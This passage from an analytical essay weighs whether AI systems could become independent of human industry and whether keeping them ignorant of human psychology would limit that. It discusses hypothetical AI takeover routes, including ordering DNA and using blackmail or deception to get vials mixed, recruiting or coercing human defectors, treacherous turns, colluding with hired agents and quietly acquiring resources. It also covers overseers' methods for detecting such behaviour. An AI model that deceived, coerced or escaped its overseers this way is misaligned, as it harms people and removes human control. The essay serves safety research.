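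The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Cutting sunlight from 70 to 40 percent of the time shrinks the final industry more than tenfold, and robots that work at a third of the speed double the mass that must come from Earth. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

They insist on full closure because of computer chips. If lunar industry imported only its chips, the mass of those imports would grow exponentially with the rest of the industry until launching them cost too much. They expect that after a couple more decades of progress, robots will be able to build lithography machines as easily as human workers do. This is the boldest step in the plan, since the most advanced lithography machines contain parts from thousands of suppliers. The first lunar chips would be much less advanced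 than Earth's. They could control an excavator, but they could not run the AI system in charge of the mines.

Metzger and colleagues use a scale on which a "mouse-level" robot learns from success and failure, while a "monkey-level" robot also models other agents and their intentions. They think mouse level is enough to make the lunar industry independent, although their timetable pairs the sixth generation with monkey level. So the robots could do the work without knowing anything about people, and the operators, rocket companies and funders on Earth would supply all the understanding of people that the plan needs.

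### When AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposes a milestone for measuring how close AI is to independence. It is reached when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that could run power stations doesn't count if people still run them. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

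Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, disagrees. In a debate published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median is about 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

#### Hands and repairs

Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that control is the bigger problem. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers some evidence for her view, with examples of fairly simple hands doing skilled work when a person controls them. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through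 them. Amputees have farmed and welded with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch.

These examples don't answer Lee's second argument, about upkeep. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless to most businesses. Upkeep also limits how fast a population of robots can grow. If 100 hours of work by one robot causes 10 hours of repairs, the robots spend a tenth of their working time on repairs. If it causes 100 hours, they can do nothing else. Lee's example is the company Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well on a university campus when he visited six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

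Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. That rise may have begun. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Lee thinks the world might need 100 million robots or more to replace human workers. If annual production is now around 50,000 and doubles every year, it will pass 100 million in 11 years.

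But Denain and Rivière say that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Li (2026) likewise writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the next test is whether they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Most robots that are worth their cost are older types. Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The rise in humanoids is therefore some evidence against Lee, but it shows little about repair costs, which he also told people to watch.

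If humanoids became useful, the supply of parts would limit production for a while. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of two types of reducer is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories.

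#### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. They would lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people use but have not written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. The lunar factory team estimated that 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, would describe their whole seed. That would fit on a memory stick, but the estimate covers only what a designer would think to record.

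Cotra replies that chip companies have good reason to train AI systems on this know-how, because making more chips is profitable. Cotra also replies that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply depends on how quickly a chip plant can provide feedback. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced plant, so a system that tested only finished chips could complete about four rounds of trial and error a year. It could learn faster by running many variations at once and measuring after each step.

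Although people hold most of this knowledge, it isn't about people. The right setting for an etching machine is a fact about gas, heat and silicon, and the materials-search system could in principle find it by experiment, without a model of humans. Learning it from the engineers would be much quicker, but the system would also learn about people. Recordings of skilled workers show how people move and when they get tired, and their notes show what they worry about and whom they blame. A company that wanted to keep knowledge of people out of its factory system would have to give up the fastest way of training it.

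#### How many people it would still take

AI systems may become self-sufficient gradually, needing fewer and fewer people. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She asks whether a thousand unskilled people might one day be enough, if they wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. Lee thinks such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered and have to be done on site, at a mine in Chile, for example.

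A rough calculation supports Lee on this point. Suppose producing chips and electricity depends on 50,000 mines, factories and power stations, and each needs one person on duty at all times. Covering every shift takes about five people per site, or 250,000 in all, even if robots do 99 percent of the work.

Cotra cares how many people AI systems would need because a small group is easier to recruit. If they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, they might find enough willing defectors or coerce enough of the unwilling. Both methods require a good understanding of human psychology. Lee doubts that people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, and hopes they wouldn't. A system that couldn't tell what its workers would tolerate would probably lose them. So a nearly independent AI might need to understand people better than one that buys what it needs at posted prices, because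 it would depend on a particular group continuing to obey.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can first keep an industry running without people, however poorly. No major industry has reached it yet. Even where the machinery is very good, output would fall to zero if all the people left. She adds that adequacy may arrive unnoticed, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it.

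### The industrial explosion

Once machines could do all the work, including building more machines, industry might grow much faster than it does now. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect this growth to happen in three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually machines the size of molecules do the building. The first stage depends on human labour, so an AI system involved in it would spend much of its time dealing with people.

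Binder estimates how fast the second stage could go, using von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The data come from US government tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, such as how much electricity an aluminium smelter uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of the output goes to people instead of new machinery, the doubling takes 20 months.

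This calculation is stronger evidence than the lunar study's one-year copying time because it uses records of real industries. But it describes an economy that has already replaced all its workers. Growth would be slower before then, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first. The calculation also starts the machines with a complete economy, so it can't show how small a self-sufficient group of industries could be.

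Binder argues that a few jobs only people can do would not limit production much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before the supply of people ran out. This depends on the workers being willing. If an AI system were acting against people's wishes, the people doing the remaining task could stop all production by walking out.

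### The molecular route

Some writers think an AI could skip robots and factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of molecules that would build things by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. Some of them, which he called assemblers, could build copies of themselves. The molecular machinery in organisms such as cyanobacteria already copies itself using air, water, minerals and sunlight.

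Biological robots are attractive because they could multiply quickly. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* comments that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and suggests growing biological robots that would then build ordinary mines and factories. If it doubled daily and never ran out of food, one gram of such robots would become a million tonnes in 40 days. The robots would also need no international supply chain.

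The chemist Richard Smalley argued from 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work, because the "fingers" holding the atoms would be too fat to fit into the space available and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules by bringing the right pieces together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. This objection matters particularly for an AI system, which would need either silicon chips or a biological substitute that could run it. Neither man persuaded the other, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate molecular manufacturing might become.

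Designing such machinery would also take experiments. AI systems can now predict the shapes of many proteins and design new ones, but some of their designs still fail in the laboratory. Lee thinks this route might need decades of work on a new kind of technology. Cotra thinks systems much more intelligent than people might find the route far sooner, and says it is hard to put a low upper limit on the chance of that.

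The usual story of how an AI would begin comes from a 2008 book chapter by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI works out which proteins it needs and e-mails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week.

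The first step in escaping human industry is therefore an order placed with a human laboratory. The order requires more than interface knowledge because many DNA synthesis companies now check both the sequence and the customer, so the system would need a believable identity and reason for buying. Getting someone to mix the vials is a bigger problem. Paying a stranger to do it as an odd job might take little understanding of people, but blackmailing or fooling one requires a model of that person's psychology.

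A system that already controlled an automated laboratory would perhaps need neither the order nor the stranger. This is a problem for domain restriction, because its supporters want such systems for research in medicine and materials. The materials-search system would be much more useful with its own laboratory, and its designers might provide one because they think a system ignorant of people could do little harm with it.

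### Running an industry and getting one started

A fully automated industry may be able to run without a model of people. It has no customers to please or wages to negotiate, and what it makes next depends on what its machines need. If a few people remain nearby, its robots can treat them as moving obstacles, which requires only the second-lowest level on the scale of knowledge.

Getting the first plant is different, because people own all the machinery that could build one. A system could try to buy or seize that machinery, but it would then face the problems of large purchases and thefts again. People might also give it the machinery. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as they can, and Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If they are right, people will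 build automated mines and factories for their own profit and look for software to run them. A system trained only in science and engineering would be a natural candidate and wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

The people who built the plant would still own it, though, and could switch it off. A plant that drew one megawatt and doubled every year would need about 15 years to reach one percent of the world's electricity. For most of that time it would depend on imported parts, and its owners, suppliers or government could stop it by withholding them. A system with no model of humans couldn't predict which of its actions would provoke them to do so. First Quantum lost its copper mine in Panama even though it employed plenty of people who understood politics. Machinery that doubled every day would reach the same one percent in about two weeks. People might not agree on a response in that time,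 so the system would have much less need to predict one.

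## What designers of restricted systems have argued

The researchers who proposed keeping AI systems ignorant of people were mostly worried about deception and wrote little about chips, mines or electricity. Their arguments are still relevant, because a system that can't persuade anyone lacks one of the main ways of acquiring resources.

### What ignorance should prevent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital proposal *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is extremely good at understanding material objects and technology but models minds only in approved, simplified ways. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. Yudkowsky hopes the restriction would stop the AI from manipulating its programmers and from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. It should also make it harder for the AI to improve itself, and prevent it from modelling hostile superintelligences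 elsewhere in the universe. He does not list limiting the AI's acquisition of resources among the benefits. The restriction would not be enough by itself, since designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction.

In one version of the design, the AI detects when its thinking about a problem is turning into a model of a mind, and switches to an approved model. In another, human monitors approve each new subject before the AI can think about it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. Yudkowsky worries about the monitors' workload if the AI tries to open a new subject involving people every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day, and if each took ten minutes to check, the job would need 1,800 people working eight-hour days. A system that buys things might well produce requests at that rate, because people influence almost every price and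 delivery date.

*Thoughts on Human Models* focuses more on how people check a system's work. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine that an AI designs a transit system for a new city and reviewers think the design looks good. If the AI has learned what reviewers approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Suppose half of the possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 90 percent of approved designs are good. If the AI's knowledge of reviewers raises the approval rate for bad designs to 80 percent, only 53 percent of approved designs are good.

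Kumar and Garrabrant never discuss resource acquisition, but their argument extends to it. If the materials-search system's plan called for 10,000 extra servers, the system would have no reason to disguise them, because it wouldn't know that reviewers might object. They also point out that if a programming error reversed a system's objective, the result would be far worse for a system built around human preferences than for one built around puzzles. This argument helps less with resource acquisition, because a puzzle-solver with no limit on its computing time would still compete with people for chips.

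Of these proposals, STEM AI comes closest to mentioning resources, through Evan Hubinger's warning about convergent instrumental goals. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he hopes that designers can prevent such goals in practice. A trained network may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. Hubinger would either prevent this search or limit it to immediate results, and he expects both to be easier in a system that doesn't model people. However, even a system limited to permitted subjects could create another that isn't. For example, an engineering system asked to speed up its calculations might write a general learning program, which could then learn about people from whatever data it received.

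### Ignorance as a barrier

Garrabrant discussed these ideas in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah thought the best argument for a system that knows only science and engineering was that it could not carry out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its overseers. To do this successfully, it would need a model of them. Shah mostly accepted this argument for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. The argument also applies to large purchases, since a system that can't bargain, hire or reassure a bank will struggle to assemble a data centre like the one in Abilene.

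*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, an AI acting against human wishes would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow systems on artificial data from a carefully chosen subject, so that the systems have no expertise in persuasion or hacking. They think there could be strong assurances that such a system could not escape human control by itself, however good it was at its subject.

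Ignorance of human society would be less of a barrier to a system that took resources or built its own industry instead of trading, but the system might still need people's earlier work to get started. The Slammer worm exploited a weakness that people had already found, and every design for self-reproducing industry starts with machines that people made.

Shah was much more afraid of a science-only system when he imagined it becoming vastly more intelligent than people. Such a system might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn that its ignorance had prevented.

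#### Keeping the evidence out

In the essay *Side-channels*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple argues that designers can prevent a system built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about human psychology. Its training data must be just as likely to occur in a universe where octopus-like minds built AI and atoms followed different laws. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, since the rules would be the same anywhere. Designers must also run the program deterministically, so that the same inputs always produce the same result, and give it no clock or network connection. The program then has only its inputs from which to work out what the outside world is like, however intelligent it is.

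Critics replied that computers leak information about themselves to the programs they run. For example, the way a processor rounds numbers reveals something about its design. Dalrymple accepts that no machine is perfect but considers the leaks tiny. Memory errors in large computing clusters occur between 0.2 and 20 times per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. At the highest of these figures, the expected number of errors during training is 0.06, and an error caused by a cosmic ray contains no useful facts about people.

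The argument is convincing for a sealed program that plays Go, but the materials-search system could not meet the condition because it needs measurements of real compounds, which would be different if atoms followed other laws. Those measurements also reflect which materials people found worth testing. A system that places orders is even further from meeting the condition, because each reply it receives is evidence about the seller. Dalrymple's method therefore works best for systems that cannot acquire anything.

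#### Borrowing another system's knowledge

Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow systems with different skills could collude. The materials-search system might find an AI agent for hire that can bargain, and pay it to obtain servers. If the agent accepted jobs through a form with a posted price, the materials-search system could make use of the agent's psychological model with only interface knowledge of its own. It would still need money and a connection to the agent, and would struggle to tell whether the agent was cheating it. But if such agents are easy to hire, ignorance of people is a much weaker barrier than it would be for a system working alone.

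### Learning as a warning

If a system has to learn about people before it can acquire many resources, overseers might catch it learning. Garrabrant gave the best argument for this in the conversation with Shah. He thought researchers might, with perhaps 20 years of hard work, learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. On this view, designers should forbid all thinking about people because that is the only restriction they might be able to enforce.

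Shah was much more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it is harder when a system's legitimate work resembles manipulation. Neither applied the idea to resource acquisition. It is harder to apply there because the knowledge a large buyer needs may be only a curve fitted to sellers' reactions, which doesn't look much like thinking about people.

Garrabrant's rough idea was to look for mutual information between a system and people, which measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about one from knowing the state of the other. Suppose a seller accepts half of all offers, and the system predicts each decision with 90 percent accuracy. Each prediction contains about 0.53 bits of information about the decision. But if half of a set of batteries will fail, an equally accurate prediction of whether each one will fail also contains about 0.53 bits. Inside the system, both predictions might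 come from curves of the same shape, and an inspector would have to know what each curve represented to tell them apart. Garrabrant didn't think ordinary mutual information was the right measure, and said nobody had yet invented the concept he needed.

He compared the problem to removing racial bias from credit scores. Developers can train a second network to predict an applicant's race from the first network's internal state, then adjust the first until the predictions fail. This works only if they know the race of enough applicants to train the second network. Designers of a restricted system would similarly need many examples of its internal states, labelled by whether it was modelling people. A fitted curve would be hard to label this way.

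#### What could count as detection

One participant in the discussion suggested counting only information about people that physics and other background facts don't explain. A forecast that electricity demand rises in cold weather might pass as physics, but one that also predicts a drop on Christmas Day would not. The test is sensible, but it would flag a system as soon as it learned anything useful about its suppliers. If overseers instead waited for signs that the system represented beliefs or intentions, they would miss a system that relied only on a fitted curve, which might be enough for quite large purchases.

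Overseers could test the system's behaviour instead of searching its internals. In a simulated market, they could make sellers refuse every order on Tuesdays, for no physical reason, and see whether the system moved its orders to other days. If it did, it would have learned something about sellers, whatever form that knowledge took. The test would teach the system that sellers have habits, so overseers should run it on a copy and then delete the copy. The result would show whether the system can learn such habits, but not whether it would use them to deceive anyone.

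Overseers would also have little warning wherever a system can learn quickly, as it could from online sellers of computing time. They would have the most time to react in slower markets such as construction loans, where large acquisitions happen, provided the system could not learn about those markets by reading.

#### What to do when the alarm sounds

Suppose half of the systems a team builds secretly model people, and its detector catches 90 percent of those and never raises a false alarm. The team discards each system that fails and builds another. Of every 100 systems, 50 pass because they don't model people and 5 pass because the detector missed them, so about 9 percent of the systems that pass model people. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that people who keep rejecting and revising designs will tend to end up with ones whose faults their checks miss. They consider this less serious than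 a system that is itself optimising for approval.

A team might instead use the alarm to train the system, which would teach it something about its overseers. Garrabrant and Shah distinguished between rewarding a system for its results, such as a correct prediction about a material, and giving it feedback on how it reached them. Results can have little to do with people, but feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about whoever gives it. Shah suggested that such feedback might increase the amount of information about people in a physics system tenfold, though he admitted he had made up the number. He thought it would make almost no difference for a system that works in sales, because the task already involves so much information about people. Overseers who want to keep a physics system ignorant of people therefore have to give up one of the main ways of correcting it.

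### When operators supply the knowledge

A restricted system will normally have operators who know a lot about people. Suppose the materials-search system discovers a cheaper cable. The company that runs it patents the cable, sells it, buys more chips with the profits and gives the system some of them. Because the company signs the contracts, the system can gain the use of the chips without having legal standing or knowing that the company exists.

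Hubinger thinks purely scientific work on protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI produce, and could give the operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that rivals can't overcome. He lists this as a benefit because the operator could use the lead to invest heavily in making other AI systems safe. But the restriction doesn't prevent a less careful operator from using the lead for something else.

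Shah doubted that science alone would take an operator that far. When a participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to gain influence, Shah answered that this seemed hard for anyone who was not already a major power. His view fits the purchase record, since lenders financed Abilene largely because they trusted Oracle to pay the rent. A restricted system would help an operator who already had contracts, credit and political contacts much more than one who lacked them.

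The pair can also grow only as fast as the operator can buy and build. If their holdings doubled every two and a half years, about as long as the Abilene data centre took to build, they would grow 16-fold in ten years. A government could easily notice that growth and regulate the operator as it would any other company. The risk is that nobody sees a reason to intervene. If a system keeps recommending more computing time in its reports, and its discoveries keep bringing in enough money to cover it, the company may approve each request as a matter of routine. The system could then acquire resources on a large scale without the company ever deciding that it should have so much.

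#### Removing goals instead of knowledge

Recent proposals for safer scientific AI mostly restrict a system's goals and actions rather than its knowledge of people. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", or ways to act on the world. Keeping a system ignorant of people limits its intelligence. Their own design, Scientist AI, may know about people but has no goals, and its only action is to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet on architecture, in which developers reduce exposure to deception and power-seeking by putting growing capability into explanation rather than open-ended action.

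A system without goals has no reason of its own to acquire chips, but its users might. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. A user could ask which message would be most likely to persuade GE Vernova to release a turbine slot. The materials-search system couldn't answer that, but Scientist AI probably could. As a defence, they propose having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm and withhold answers above a set threshold. That copy must know a lot about people to foresee harm to them, so this defence can't be combined with keeping the system ignorant of human society. Bengio and colleagues add that laws and treaties would be necessary.

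*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The predictor only makes predictions, and either a separate program, called a scaffold, or a group of people decides what to do with them. Designers write the scaffold as ordinary code that auditors can read. It might contain a line that limits spending on rented computing to $1,000 a day, which is much easier to check than a limit that a neural network has learned. The operator could also easily change that line to raise the limit to $1 billion. The paper leaves the design of a complete agent with tools to later work.

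Designers could also limit how far ahead a system plans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a "myopic" system, which pursues only immediate or short-term rewards, could avoid the goal of acquiring resources, at least to some degree. A system that pursued only today's results would have no reason to order a turbine for delivery in 2031. But the paper also predicts that economic pressure will push developers towards autonomous systems, because human supervision is expensive. A company that profits from its system's discoveries would face that pressure, and might see handing purchasing over to the system as an obvious way to save money.

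### What ignorance costs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the behaviorist genie in a comment on the Arbital page. He would be shocked if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety, and he doubted they would gain much safety from it. He argued that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good reason not to rely on a system's ignorance of people alone, but a weaker reason to reject that ignorance as one of several precautions, since any precaution can fail. Bengio and colleagues limit both goals and affordances for this reason, although they think removing either should be enough.

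Shah had explained the loss of usefulness in terms of information in his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Twenty bits would reduce about a million possible behaviours to one. The most useful systems will have the most such information, and so will understand people well. Suppose the operators of the materials-search system ask for a room-temperature superconductor but forget to say that it must not be poisonous. A system that knew about people would add that requirement, while one that did not might recommend a material that nobody could safely handle.

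The trade-off is weaker for some tasks than for others. Someone can precisely specify the electrical resistance they want at 20 degrees Celsius without revealing much about themselves. Shah thought that a system's task largely determines how much it models people, and that the source of its training feedback matters less. He favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from ones such as sales and marketing. By this division, buying at a posted price is closer to physics, while bargaining over a turbine slot is clearly closer to sales. A designer who followed Shah's advice would leave the bargaining to people and so depend on the operators.

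Even engineering is hard to separate from human society. To design a faster processor that existing factories could make, a system must know what their machines can do, how long each step takes and which materials suppliers can deliver. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest having people, or other systems that don't model humans, convert useful tasks into precise problems that don't involve people. That might work well for finding a material with a given resistance. It is harder to apply to their own example of a transit system, because its purpose is to take people where they want to go.

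#### Whether the plan could succeed

Garrabrant's case for the approach was that someone might be able to build a very capable system that only does science, that it might be safer than the alternatives, and that its discoveries might be enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. If each of these had an independent 30 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 3 percent. Garrabrant didn't claim that the plan was likely to work, but he was dissatisfied with every existing plan and wanted researchers to study this one because it carried different kinds of risk.

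Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three parts, and thought iterated amplification was a better alternative. In iterated amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones, use AI to help answer them, and train the next AI on the results. Shah judged this kind of approach more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoids modelling people, though his figure was an intuition. He and Garrabrant both suspected that they had not presented amplification as well as its inventor would.

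Shah and Garrabrant disagreed partly about how a machine learns to reason. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had convinced Shah that AI could do some excellent science without modelling people. But he thought it unlikely that a system could be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from human reasoning, because that would require something like repeating evolution. Developers have so far built general reasoners by training them on human text, as he expected. Garrabrant admitted that a system which discovered reasoning for itself might think in an alien way that its designers struggled to understand. Inspectors would then find it harder to detect when it began to learn about people.

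Hubinger raises a problem that would remain even if the plan succeeded. Researchers can't use STEM AI to help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. STEM AI's discoveries could still make those systems easier to build. A better semiconductor, for example, would make computing cheaper for every developer, including those who train their systems on the full range of human writing.
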